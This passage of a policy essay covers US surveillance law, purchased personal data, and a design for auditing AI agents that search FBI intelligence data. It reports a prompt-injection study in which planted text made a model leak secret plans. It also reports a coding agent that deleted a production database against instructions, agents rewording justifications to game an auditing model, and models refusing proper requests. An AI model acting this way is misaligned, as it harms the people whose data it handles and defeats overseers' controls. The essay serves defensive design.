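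Another danger is that staff and agents learn to satisfy the auditor. Query Assistant rates a proposed search as low, medium or high risk and explains why, and its developers were exploring machine learning to help users write their reasons. These features could teach people to apply the standard properly, but a user could also reword a weak reason until the rating improved. An AI agent could try a hundred versions in a minute. The FBI should keep every draft and its rating so a reviewer can see whether the facts changed or only the wording.

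For the same reason, the team that built the auditing model should not be the one that checks it. The FBI's auditors developed Query Assistant with the contractor whose agreement ends in 2026, so they may lose much of the knowledge needed to maintain it. The Justice Department's lawyers are a better choice because they already report to the court and have a long record of finding violations. They would need direct access to the search records, which they now lack, and engineers who could examine the model.

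The lawyers could also mix test cases with known answers into the searches that the model reviews, such as a request to look up 133 arrested protesters with a plausible justification attached. The FBI and the model's developers should not see these cases in advance. The quarterly report to the court could then give the share of test cases the model caught alongside the measured error rate. The court can appoint outside advisers with technical expertise, who could choose some of the test cases.

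## Purchased and other bulk data outside court-approved procedures

The Justice Department's audits and the FISC's yearly review apply to data collected under FISA. Intelligence agencies also use three kinds of bulk personal data that FISA mostly does not cover: messages they intercept abroad, records they buy from companies, and material anyone can find on the web. The executive branch has written rules for all three, and some resemble minimization procedures. But the FISC does not approve these rules, and agencies report violations within the executive branch and to Congress rather than to a judge.

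### Collection abroad under Executive Order 12333

Where the NSA collects data largely determines which rules apply. If it gets the Karachi target's email to the Houston supplier from an American email company, Section 702 applies. If it copies the same email from a cable or server in another country, Executive Order 12333 applies. No statute authorizes that overseas collection, as Goitein told senators.

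The order requires each agency to follow guidelines that the Attorney General has approved. For the NSA and the Defense Department's other intelligence units, these are in the department's Manual 5240.01, issued in 2016. A unit may deliberately collect information about an American only if the information fits a listed category, such as foreign intelligence, and the unit reasonably believes its mission requires it. Staff must tailor their searches, and each unit must have written procedures for documenting why it searches unevaluated data for information about an American. An annex adds rules for intercepted communications. According to *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, an agency may target an American with methods that would require a warrant in a criminal case only if the Attorney General finds probable cause that the person is a foreign power or an agent of one.

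A law Congress passed in 2014 generally gives agencies five years to delete communications they acquire without a court order or a party's consent, with exceptions that include foreign intelligence and evidence of a crime. Executive Order 14086, which adds safeguards for foreigners, is also still in effect, according to Tech Policy Press.

These rules share much of their content with the Section 702 procedures. But the Defense Secretary and the Attorney General can rewrite the manual without a judge's approval, and the FISC's rulings on processing and filtering tools interpret only Section 702. If the NSA ran a language model over emails copied abroad, executive branch lawyers would decide whether producing a nightly summary of each American correspondent counted as a search.

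### What the agencies buy

Phone apps, advertising networks and other businesses sell records of what people do, and the agencies buy some of them. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026) collects press reports about the military's purchases. U.S. Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. The Defense Intelligence Agency received phone location data that included people in the United States. Several military branches bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day, some of which reveal browsing history.

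Federal agencies still buy data. FBI director Kash Patel told senators in March 2026 that the bureau buys information lawfully and that it "has led to some valuable intelligence for us" (Uren, 2026). Demand Progress' *Intelligence Court Finds Failures to Follow FISA Rules* (2026) reports that in April the research group Citizen Lab listed the U.S. military among the customers of Webloc, a tool that tracks hundreds of millions of people through data from apps and advertising.

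A group of ODNI's senior advisers found that the agencies did not know how much data they were buying, what types they had or what they were doing with it, according to EPIC's *ODNI Releases Partially Declassified Report on Data Purchases*. ODNI published its first public report on the subject in September 2026, with statistics on sensitive purchases and some of the spending. Sherman (2026) argues in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?* that Congress should require the same reporting from federal law enforcement. The Intercept (2025) reported that ODNI also planned a single portal through which agencies could use purchased data. A portal could give auditors one place to log searches, but it would also make datasets easier to combine.

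Agencies justify buying this data by pointing out that others already do. ODNI's policy notes that companies and foreign adversaries purchase it and that it often has critical intelligence value. An agency that refused to examine it might know less about Americans' exposure than a hostile government does.

The Defense Department's manual and ODNI's policy both define "publicly available" information to include whatever the public can get by subscription or purchase, and the manual lets units collect such information about Americans if their mission requires it. If a broker sells location data from the supplier's phone, that data can therefore fall into the same category as a newspaper article about his company.

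### The 2024 framework and its present status

ODNI issued a framework for purchased data in May 2024 and later replaced it with a binding memorandum, *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024). The memorandum appears to remain in force. ODNI amended it in February 2025 and still lists it, although all such policies are under review "for compliance with Executive direction", according to ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Memorandums* web page. In May 2026 the Space Force issued instructions for applying the memorandum.

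Its main rules cover "sensitive" purchased data. A dataset qualifies if it contains a substantial volume of identifying information about Americans, or more than a trivial amount of data on matters such as health, religion or finances, or on activities that reveal someone's routine over time. Before buying, an agency must check its legal authority, examine the data's origin and quality, and decide whether the likely value outweighs the risks to privacy. The agency's head, or a senior official the head appoints, must approve the purchase.

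After that, the memorandum leaves much more to the agency, which decides whether the data needs enhanced safeguards and, if so, must adopt at least one measure. ODNI's suggestions include a written reason and a senior official's approval before a search for a known American, which would be close to the Section 702 rule. But an agency could satisfy the memorandum by limiting how many staff have access. The agency must periodically review whether to keep the data but has no deadline for deleting it. Just Security also objects that each agency decides for itself what counts as a "substantial" volume.

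These rules do not cover free material on the web because the agency did not buy it, so only the Attorney General's guidelines and some general principles apply. The memorandum also exempts data that an agency obtains for research and development, if the agency notifies ODNI and a review board oversees the work. Purchased location histories used to train a model could qualify. The exemption ends if the agency uses the data for another purpose, but the memorandum does not specify whether giving analysts the finished model counts as one.

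The U.S. Space Force's *Headquarters Space Force Guidance Memorandum on Proper Use of Commercially Available Information* (2026) sets different safeguards for different kinds of data. Each level below includes the safeguards of the levels above it.

| Level | Examples | Added safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Not sensitive | Public posts under a real name | Audits of searches; legal review every three years |
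| Moderately sensitive | General location data; posts under a username | Limits on searches; yearly legal review; filtering where appropriate |
| Highly sensitive | Precise location data; demographic details | Access only for named staff; legal review before sharing |
| Extremely sensitive | Persistent location data; medical or financial records | Approval before searches |

This is a better model than a list of options, because a unit that buys medical records cannot choose to skip approvals. The military still checks itself, however, and the U.S. Space Force acknowledges that it has few privacy officers to do the reviews. Space Force units have nine months to comply. The scale also grades each dataset separately when the agency acquires it, but the main risk from AI comes from combining datasets.

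### How software builds a profile from harmless records

Suppose an agency investigating the invented Houston supplier, Tobias Wrenfield, gives a language model access to a broker's location file and the open web. The model might work as follows:

1. The location file contains a phone with no name attached. It spends its nights at one house and its working days at Wrenfield Controls.
2. County property records name Wrenfield as the owner of the house.
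3. From June the phone spends its nights at an apartment across town, and every Tuesday evening it is at a church.
4. The church's website lists a Tuesday meeting for people recovering from alcoholism.
5. An anonymous user of a trade forum complains about legal bills and a delayed customs refund. The model judges from the details and the writing style that the user is Wrenfield.

The model's output then describes Wrenfield as separated from his wife, recovering from alcoholism, in need of money and possibly open to an illegal sale. None of the five records would embarrass him on its own. If the agency had learned of the separation from his intercepted email, the minimization procedures would have kept it out of any report, but they do not apply when software infers the same fact from a broker's file.

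Any step could also be wrong. For example, the church may hold choir practice on Tuesdays, or another exporter may have written the post. A study cited by Just Security found that five language models overestimated the probability that their answers were correct by 20 to 60 percent. An analyst who fears blame for ignoring a warning may accept the profile anyway.

Agencies combined databases before language models existed, but their software mostly needed a shared identifier, such as a name or phone number, to link two records. Language models can carry out the fifth step without a shared identifier, as the experiments on Hacker News users showed. They can also read reports and posts that nobody has sorted into fields, so a few staff can profile many people.

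An analyst can also work in the opposite direction by asking who in a dataset is likely to attend a protest against immigration enforcement. ODNI's memorandum forbids agencies from using purchased data for the purpose of punishing people solely for exercising their rights. A unit that compiled a list of likely attendees to "plan for crowds" could claim to comply, and the people listed would have no way to know they were on it.

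### What Carpenter covers

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) is the Supreme Court's main ruling on aggregated records. Police had compelled phone companies to turn over records of which cell towers a robbery suspect's phone had used. Each record placed the phone near one tower at one moment, but the Court reasoned that together they formed a detailed chronicle of his movements. It held that getting seven days of these records was a Fourth Amendment search even though the phone companies already held them, and that the government generally needs a warrant for such a search.

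The Court kept the ruling narrow. It did not consider collection techniques involving foreign affairs or national security, and it left in place the older rule that people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for records they share with a business. It also did not address purchased data, because the police had used court orders.

In June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police looking for a bank robber in Virginia had obtained Google location data on phones within 150 meters of the robbed credit union around the time of the crime. A lower court had found no search, because the suspect had voluntarily exposed only two hours of data. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that acquiring the data was a search.

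Agencies argue that these cases limit what the government may compel a company to hand over, whereas a broker sells willingly. They openly assert that they need no warrant for purchases (Gilmore 2025). But Matthew Tokson, the law professor who wrote in 2011 that privacy violations require exposure to another person, argues in *When the Government Buys Sensitive Personal Data* (2023) that law enforcement purchases of sensitive data probably violate the Fourth Amendment.

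*Chatrie* supports the argument that people keep a privacy interest in location records that a company sells to the government. The suspect in that case kept his privacy interest even though he had chosen to let Google record his movements, so a company's willingness to sell the records is a weak reason for him to lose it. The government can reply that the Fourth Amendment has not usually stopped police from buying what anyone else may buy. The Supreme Court has not decided the question.

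Even a ruling against purchases would protect only part of Wrenfield's profile. The agency would need a warrant for the phone's movements, but not for the property records, the church's website or the forum post. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* concern acquiring location data, and neither holds that combining other kinds of lawfully obtained records is itself a search.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Defense Department

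With so few legal limits on purchased data, a pilot contract between the Defense Department and Anthropic became the subject of a public dispute in early 2026. Anthropic's Claude model was running on the military's classified systems under the contract, which prohibited its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to remove both restrictions and permit "any lawful use", but Anthropic refused.

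Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the law had fallen behind the technology. He said the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could combine these scattered records into a full picture of anyone's life "automatically and at massive scale". The company still supports the use of its models for foreign intelligence.

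The department's chief technology officer said the department needed no further restriction because the law and its own policies already bar mass surveillance of Americans. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in such surveillance and would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. Democratic control is a serious argument for the department's position, since voters can remove the officials who direct the military but not a software supplier's executives. A term as vague as "mass domestic surveillance" could also leave commanders unsure whether the model would be available for a lawful mission.

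The two sides partly meant different things by the same words. Just Security explains that the government doesn't count purchased data, or Americans' messages collected under foreign intelligence programs, as mass domestic surveillance. An official could therefore sincerely promise never to conduct it and still approve the profile of Wrenfield.

In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label the government more often gives to companies with suspected ties to hostile states. Anthropic sued. In August, a federal judge in California found the designation illegal and called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). In September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic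 as supply chain risk*, 2026). The outcomes probably differed because the courts were reviewing separate designations. The department had used two statutes, and Lawfare reported that Anthropic planned to challenge one designation in California and the other in the federal appeals court in Washington.

OpenAI announced its own agreement hours after Hegseth's declaration. The original terms allowed use for all lawful purposes, required compliance with the Fourth Amendment, FISA and Executive Order 12333, and barred "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* argued that these terms did not stop the department from analyzing purchased data. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later acknowledged the deal was "rushed".

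The company revised the contract within days. The new terms prohibit intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberately tracking them with commercially acquired personal data. They also exclude the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, unless the parties modify the contract.

The revision addresses Amodei's main example more directly than the law does, but its requirement of intent is a weakness. An analyst who asks a model to find foreign procurement agents in a file that consists mostly of Americans' movements is not deliberately tracking any American. Yet the model may profile thousands of Americans to answer, just as surveillance of the Karachi target incidentally collects the supplier's emails. Section 702's rules govern what happens after such incidental collection, whereas the published terms do not establish how long the department may keep the profiles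 or who may search them.

### Contract terms as a substitute for minimization

By May 2026 the department had agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to deploy their models on classified networks for "lawful operational use". How much these agreements protect Americans depends on whether anyone can detect a breach and act on it.

A company sees at most the requests that reach its model, and perhaps none if the department runs the model itself. OpenAI said it would keep its own safety software running and keep staff with security clearances involved, which is more than most suppliers of military software offer. But a request to summarize the movements of device 4471 does not show that the device's owner is American or that the department bought the records. To judge the request, OpenAI's staff would need to know where the data came from, and the department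 has little reason to tell them.

Proving a breach of contract would also be difficult. As *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* explains, a use that is only arguably illegal does not violate a clause requiring a lawful purpose. Courts have decided so few national security cases that little is clearly illegal. If a contract refers to the department's own regulations, the department can change them.

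Only the company and the government can enforce such a contract. Wrenfield has no right to see it or sue under it. A company that suspected a violation could complain, end the agreement or go to court, but it would risk losing its government business. Anthropic's experience will make other suppliers weigh that risk carefully, and the department could move the work to another company's model. An agency that dislikes a FISC ruling can appeal, but it can't take its data to a different court, and it must report its own violations to the FISC. Tech Policy Press adds that company limits on surveillance protect only Americans.

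One advantage of contracts is that a company can refuse a use before Congress or the courts have considered it. It can also train the model to refuse certain requests, which doesn't depend on anyone detecting a breach. But the model may refuse lawful work by mistake, and an analyst can avoid a refusal by building a profile in steps that each look innocent. Contracts would work better alongside legal rules, with a duty to log each dataset's source and a right for the department's inspector general to compare the logs with the contract's terms.

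In June 2026 the Trump administration rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and the framework that went with it. The replacement requires respect for Americans' civil liberties but, as Just Security notes, gives no details, which it leaves to a governance framework due in September.

### The British rules for bulk personal datasets

In the United Kingdom, Part 7 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires an intelligence service to have a warrant to keep or examine a "bulk personal dataset", an electronic collection of personal information in which most people are not, and are unlikely to become, of interest to the service. The rule applies whether the service bought the data, received it from another department or copied it from the web. Data obtained under another of the act's warrants can be covered by that warrant's safeguards instead.

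A minister issues the warrant, and a Judicial Commissioner, a current or former senior judge, must approve it. One warrant may cover a whole class of datasets, such as travel records. A service needs a specific warrant for health records, for datasets with a substantial proportion of sensitive personal data, and for cases that raise novel or contentious issues. Staff may select data for examination only for purposes named in the warrant and only when doing so is necessary and proportionate. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner inspects the services, and people who suspect misuse can complain to a special tribunal.

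Under these rules, a British service would need a warrant to keep a broker's file of Houston phone movements and run any model over it. The American debate about whether software is processing data or searching it would matter less, because the warrant is required before either. However, no judge reviews each search, so the British system protects an individual less at that stage than a search warrant would.

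In 2024, Parliament amended the act to create a warrant for examining datasets that stay on another organization's computers, such as a broker's database that a service searches without copying. It also created a lighter process for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. The head of a service can authorize these, within categories that a Judicial Commissioner has approved. This saves effort on material such as published news archives, but it has the same weakness as the Space Force's scale, since several datasets that each deserve little protection could together produce Wrenfield's profile.

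Warrants do not guarantee compliance either. In 2023 the tribunal found that MI5, the domestic security service, had for years unlawfully held data in systems without proper safeguards for its retention and deletion. This resembles the FBI's failure to delete 72 million items. Still, the British approach would suit the United States in one respect, because agencies buy datasets far less often than they run searches. The FISC could therefore review the main types of dataset each year, much as it reviews certifications.

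### U.S. bills on data purchases

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have barred federal agencies, including the Defense Department, from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The House passed it in 2024 with bipartisan support, but the Senate never took it up.

The Government Surveillance Reform Act, S. 4082, includes a similar ban and would renew Section 702 with a warrant requirement for searches about Americans. The Freedom of the Press Foundation says the ban would cover both law enforcement and intelligence agencies. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) calls the Act the best bill for renewing Section 702, partly because it would limit warrantless AI analysis of Americans' communications. A narrower provision in a House intelligence bill, *H.R. 5167* (2025), would require defense intelligence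 units to avoid buying the same data twice.

The reform bill is still pending in early December and will expire if Congress does not pass it before the new session begins in January. If leaders attach a simple renewal of Section 702 to the defense bill, supporters of the purchase ban would lose the deadline that gives them leverage. Goitein also warns against adding a warrant rule to Section 702 without banning purchases, because agencies could then buy some of the same information from brokers.

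Because the ban is tied to the warrant requirement, it would usefully stop more purchases now that the Supreme Court has widened the protection of location data in *Chatrie*. But it would not reach records that never required a warrant, such as Wrenfield's property deed. It would also not limit how agencies use the datasets they already hold.

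## Building the rules into an AI-assisted workflow

Suppose the Karachi target belongs to a procurement network under U.S. sanctions. The FBI has an open investigation into the network and receives the messages of four of its foreign members. An analyst asks an AI agent, "Who in the United States has been in contact with this network?" The question is reasonable, but an agent with free access to the data could break most of the rules while answering it. It could search for every American it came across, use messages the FBI should have deleted, and mention Wrenfield's divorce in a summary about pressure sensors.

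The FBI could write the rules into the model's instructions and rely on the model to follow them. Or it could use software to control the model's access to the data and block any step the rules forbid. It will probably need both, because software can check whether a supervisor approved a search but not whether the reasons were good. How much to leave to the model depends on how well models respect privacy in practice, which researchers have tested since 2024.

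### How well models keep information where it belongs

Most of these tests use the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which may properly go to a physician but not to a bank's loan officer. The minimization procedures follow a similar logic when they let an export-control officer learn of Wrenfield's shipping offer but not of his divorce.

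*MPCI-Bench* (2026) describes an early test, ConfAIde (2024), that used invented scenarios to see whether models could judge if sharing a piece of information was appropriate. PrivacyLens, also from 2024, added a step in which the model used tools to act, such as by sending a message. It showed that models can know a privacy norm and still not follow it, according to Shim, Karim and colleagues in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026).

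The tests from 2026 give agents whole tasks. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tests nine models on writing workplace messages from files that mix facts the recipient needs with sensitive ones. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) introduces PrivacyBench, a benchmark of 986 sequences of four to eight tasks across email, calendar and notes. The benchmark lists who may learn each sensitive fact, but the agent never sees the list. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests 12 agents on 936 tasks in applications such as Gmail and Slack.

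| Test | What counts as one case | Cases with a leak, best to worst system |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | One workplace task | 15.8% to 50.9% |
| Staab and colleagues | A sequence of about six tasks, by agents without added privacy defenses | 47.1% to 87.0% |
| Guo and colleagues | One task | 32.5% to 94.4% |

These rates are too high to predict how often agents leak information in ordinary use, because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks in which another agent had already leaked something. The models tested in CI-Work, such as GPT-5 and Grok-3, are also no longer the strongest. The patterns in the results are more useful to an intelligence agency than the rates themselves.

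Agents protected obvious identifiers much better than details that are sensitive only in context. On average, the agents in AgentCIScope leaked 29.4 percent of Social Security numbers but 84.7 percent of personal preferences. An agent that drafted a report on the network might remove Wrenfield's phone number but leave in the trade fair that identifies him. In CI-Work, models also leaked more when they wrote to superiors than to subordinates, and intelligence reports mostly go to superiors.

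More capable agents were not reliably safer. Every agent in AgentCIScope completed more than 93 percent of its tasks, even the agents that leaked in nearly every task. In CI-Work, the model with the lowest leak rate conveyed only about half of the information that recipients needed. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 32.5 percent of tasks in one agent framework and 43.6 percent in another, so an agency would have to test its complete system rather than rely on a model's published score.

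### Rules in the instructions and rules in software

Staab and colleagues found that a general privacy reminder changed the share of steps without a leak by at most 3.2 percentage points, sometimes for the worse. When the model instead planned each disclosure before acting and considered what the recipient could infer from it, the share of sequences without a leak rose by 22 to 55 points. This approach still leaves the model to decide what to disclose.

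Specific rules work better than reminders. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested rules much like those of an intelligence agency, including limits on which records a user may open, fields to mask and actions that need two approvals. In test cases designed to provoke a violation, Claude Sonnet 5 broke the rules more than 98 percent of the time when it had not seen them. With the rules in its instructions, it broke them in 13 to 15 percent of cases and also refused about 9 percent of proper requests. A separate model, trained to check each proposed action, let violations through in about 8 percent of cases. That is a large improvement, but a database can enforce some rules every time, for example by rejecting any search for an American that lacks a valid approval number.

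Instructions can also work differently from one model to the next. In *SOCpilot* (2026), a test of models that plan responses to cyberattacks, the same written rules made GPT-5.2 slightly more compliant and Claude Sonnet 4.6 much less compliant. An agency that relies on instructions could therefore lose a safeguard when it upgrades its model. All the violations in the test involved steps that needed approval, and software that removed unapproved steps reduced the risk without reducing how much of the task the models covered.

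Nathalie Baracaldo of IBM Research calls this reliance on instructions "Pretty Please" enforcement. Her example is a coding agent that deleted a company's production database after its user had clearly told it to change nothing. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) separates exact rules, which software can enforce with certainty, from vague ones, which need a model's judgment. In the query standard, the approval and the deletion date are exact, but "reasonably tailored" and "necessary" are vague, so the software should make a person judge those terms and record the answer.

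Intercepted messages are another reason to keep the controls outside the model, because a member of the network who suspects surveillance could include a sentence meant to mislead any AI that reads it. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), a model instructed not to leak data sent top-secret merger plans to an attacker in every trial, because planted text described the request as a mandatory audit. One of the study's rules, enforced outside the model, blocks outgoing email once the agent has received both untrusted text and sensitive data.

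*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a design called CaMeL that goes further by splitting the work between two models. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan, while the other reads the untrusted text but cannot use tools. A conventional program carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the rules before every action. In the FBI analyst's case, the plan might be to search the four foreign accounts and request approval for any U.S. address worth following up. Wrenfield's address would enter the plan as data from a particular message, and nothing in that message could remove the approval step.

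Researchers disagree about how much such controls reduce a tool's usefulness. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL's loss as comparatively modest, but a rerun in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found that turning on CaMeL's rules blocked every attack and made task completion collapse. Shim and colleagues got a better trade-off with software that labels each record's owner and checks every attempt to write or share data. Leaks fell to between 0 and 3.3 percent of protected items, while the agent completed 72.4 percent of ordinary tasks, against 75.9 percent under the best alternative. An agency would need to measure this loss on its own work, since analysts who find a tool useless will look for a way around it.

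### The National Academies study

The idea of enforcing surveillance rules in software is older than AI agents. In 2014 President Obama directed the intelligence agencies to study whether software could provide alternatives to bulk collection, and ODNI asked the National Academies to examine the question. The National Research Council's *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015) concluded that targeted collection could not fully replace bulk collection, but that controls on how agencies use the collected data could help protect people who are not targets.

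The study describes a system in which the agency isolates the data so that nobody can reach it directly. A program called a guard checks each query against the rules and logs the query and its results, and auditors review the log. The committee expected nearly all the necessary techniques to be ready for large-scale use within five years, but left it to policymakers to decide whether they were worth the cost.

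The National Research Council considered the guard the main weak point and advised keeping it as simple as possible, because complicated inputs can hide something harmful. This advice suits AI agents, which can write long, persuasive requests. To keep persuasive writing from affecting the result, the guard should accept only a short form with fixed fields for the search terms, dates, investigation number, approval number and reference numbers of the messages that supply the facts.

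The committee thought it impractical to closely control what analysts did with search results, because analysts used spreadsheets and other commercial programs and shared work with colleagues. AI agents make such control easier in one respect, because they work in an environment the agency controls. The agency can confine an agent and record each step it takes until the analyst copies the answer elsewhere.

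### Labels on each record

Each message needs at least three labels: the legal authority under which the government collected it, the date by which the agency must delete it, and whether the people in it are Americans. Without these facts, neither a model nor a guard can apply the rules. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, showed this with ordinary office requests. In one, a user asks an assistant to send a new engineer everything in the onboarding folder. One file, "Team Reference Sheet", is restricted to managers and human resources staff, but the assistant has no way to see that restriction.

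Five models broke the rules in 95.3 percent of the risky cases. When the researchers put the company's general rules in the instructions, the models still broke them in 40.7 percent, because they lacked information about which files and people the rules covered. An external checker with access to the labels classified 93 percent of all cases correctly, compared with 69 percent for one that only scanned the visible text. Even with complete labels, it missed about one violation in eight, mostly because its rules did not cover every situation.

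The authority label matters when an agent combines sources. If the analyst's file also contains location records from a broker, a summary that draws on both should follow the stricter rules. The National Research Council warned that systems of this kind tend to put everything under the most restrictive rules, which is one reason agencies have hardly used them. Labeling each sentence of a summary instead of the whole document would reduce the problem.

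The U.S.-person label needs extra protection because it is in effect a list of Americans. Only the guard should be able to read it, and nobody should be able to search by it. It should also have a separate value for "unknown", because the FBI presumes, rather than finds, that a person of unknown location is foreign.

Failures would show up as records with missing labels, messages marked foreign despite a U.S. street address in the signature, and messages still stored after their deletion date. Software can count all of these without showing anyone the messages. The agency should also measure how long a correction takes. When the FBI learns that an account belongs to an American, every message from it should carry the new label the same day.

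### A gateway that checks each search

The guard, or gateway, should be the only route to raw data. Before it retrieves anything, it would check that:

- the analyst's training is current and the investigation is open;
- the analyst has recorded a purpose;
- any search for an American has a written reason and an approval;
- the terms and dates match what the supervisor or attorney approved;
- the messages cited as facts exist, and the analyst obtained them through an earlier lawful search.

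The last check would stop an AI agent from finding Wrenfield's messages in an index and then writing a reason to search for them. The gateway cannot determine whether the cited messages support the reason. A second model could flag messages that don't seem to support it, but the supervisor should decide whether they do.

The main argument for a single gateway comes from the FBI's participants filter, which retrieved Americans' messages without going through the checks on the search form. If the database accepts requests only from the gateway, neither a new menu nor a tool that an AI agent writes for itself can avoid the gateway's checks.

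To check whether the gateway is working, the agency can compare the gateway's log with the database's own count of retrievals. Any difference means that someone or something has bypassed the gateway. The National Research Council also recommended sending forbidden queries through the running system, which it considered the only practical way to test such a mechanism. The FBI could, for example, request Wrenfield's address with an expired approval.

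The procedures allow searches without prior approval when life is at risk, so the gateway needs an emergency override. If analysts use the override more and more often, either the normal process is too slow or people are abusing the exception.

### Permissions and limits for the agent

The AI agent should work under the analyst's login, with the same permissions or fewer. Many automated tools have their own accounts with broad access, so an analyst could use such a tool to read data he or she isn't allowed to open. Models are also poor at working out permissions themselves. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) describes a test, OrgAccess, in which even GPT-4.1 struggled when several access rules applied at once. The database should therefore enforce the permissions. The agency can test this by running the agent from the account of an employee who lacks FISA training, and the control fails if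 the agent retrieves any messages.

Even an agent with the right permissions can search too much. The number of searches needs a limit because a large increase would overwhelm the Justice Department's auditors and because small error rates add up. If an agent avoids leaks in 89.5 percent of its steps, the best result in PrivacyBench for an agent without added privacy defenses, it has only about an even chance of completing six steps without a leak.

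The gateway would have to enforce these limits by counting. Labels alone are not enough because, as the National Research Council pointed out, a tag on each record can control who sees it but cannot enforce a rule such as "trace contacts for at most two hops". The gateway could number each address by its steps from the original four accounts and refuse to go beyond one step without a new justification. It could also return only a count when a search matches thousands of messages, and send any request covering more than five Americans to an attorney as a batch job.

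The figure of five is arbitrary, and a real network might have fifteen American suppliers. But FBI staff who search the data have averaged only a few searches for Americans a year, so a request for more than five would be unusual. Many requests for exactly five names, or several similar requests from one analyst in a day, would suggest that people were splitting up batches to avoid the attorney.

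### Links from summaries to sources

Each sentence that an AI agent writes about the network should carry the reference numbers of the messages it is based on. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) showed that without them, deleted information can survive in summaries. The researchers gave a model a secret code, let the system build a summary of its memory and deleted the original record. A single question then recovered the code in about two-thirds of cases. In another experiment, only the separate parts of the code and a public rule for combining them survived, and three models reconstructed the code in 62 to 99 percent of cases.

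When the system used recorded links to remove or rebuild every summary that depended on the deleted record, the researchers recovered nothing. The experiment had complete links and simple summaries that copied the original text, so real systems will probably do worse. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a summary that drops details without recording its sources removes the information needed to trace a later deletion. The agency therefore has to create the links when the agent writes the summary.

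The same links would let an analyst check a summary against Wrenfield's own words before sharing it, although a model can cite a real message that does not support the claim.

An agency could test deletion the way Saleh and colleagues did. It could plant an invented message in the store, let the agent summarize it, then delete the message and ask the agent about it. It would then ask the same question of a copy of the system that never held the message. If only the first system gives the answer, the deletion was incomplete.

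### Logs that auditors can use

Giving auditors an agent's full transcript would expose Americans' correspondence to more people, and most checks don't need the content. The permanent log could instead record the time, the responsible person, the gateway's decision and the approval number, with a code in place of each address. An auditor could then confirm that an approval came before every search for an American and look for unusual patterns without learning Wrenfield's name. To judge whether the reason for a search was good, the auditor would open the full records for a sample of searches, and the system would log that access too.

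The log must also be hard to alter. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) proposes a tamper-evident log of an agent's actions and the decisions to allow or block them. A common method is to include in each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry, so that changing an old entry invalidates every later code. If the FBI sent the latest code to the Justice Department and the FISC each day, it could not change earlier entries undetected. Gaps in the numbering, or planted violations that never appear in the log, would reveal a logging failure.

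Agencies could make much of this system public. The National Research Council compared it to cryptography, where the method can be open as long as the key stays secret. Outsiders could inspect the gateway's rules and auditing software while the searches remained classified.

### The request from start to finish

The table shows, step by step, how this design handles the analyst's question. The four accounts have exchanged 500 messages with 300 people since January, and eleven of those people appear to be in the United States.

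| What the machine does | Rule it meets | Where a person must act |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the request under the analyst's login | Only trained staff may search | The analyst selects the investigation and writes the purpose |
| Proposes a search of the four foreign accounts since January | Query standard | The analyst checks the accounts and dates, and opts in to Section 702 data |
| Runs the search and leaves out expired or restricted messages | Deletion deadlines and access limits | No stop |
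| Reads the results and finds the messages about buying or shipping goods | Still part of the approved search | No stop |
| Reports that eleven correspondents appear to be American and that two discussed purchases, without names or grouped messages | Extra rules for searches about Americans | **Stop:** the analyst decides whether either lead justifies a search |
| Fills in a form to search for Wrenfield from March 1, citing the messages of March 3 and 5 | Written reason and prior approval | **Stop:** the analyst explains the reason, and a supervisor or attorney approves it |
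| Compares the search with the approval and runs it | Reasonable tailoring | No stop if they match |
| Summarizes the results with links to each message | Summary treated as raw data | **Stop:** the analyst opens the messages and decides which facts are foreign intelligence |
| Drafts a report that refers to "a U.S. person" | Masking and the "necessary" test | **Stop:** the analyst checks each claim and removes identifying details before sharing |
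| Sends the log to the Justice Department | Audit of searches for Americans | Lawyers review the search and its reason |

The fifth step departs from the analyst's request. A literal answer would list eleven Americans, including the target's cousin in Ohio, who wrote only about a wedding. She did have contact with the network, but information about her is not necessary to stop the shipments. Grouping the messages by person could also count as a search under the FISC's March 2026 ruling, as the press has described it, so it is safer to stop before the agent produces any names.

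The second correspondent is a freight broker in Newark whom a member of the network asked about the price of a container. The AI agent could fill in the form correctly, and the gateway would find that the cited message exists. But asking for a price is weak evidence that further messages would contain foreign intelligence, so a careful attorney would probably refuse the search. Only a person's judgment protects the broker here, so the software must require it before the search.

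The stop before sharing is a design choice for the FBI, since the FISC's order on analyst review covers only the NSA. It is sensible given how often AI agents leak contextual details in tests.

### What the design cannot fix

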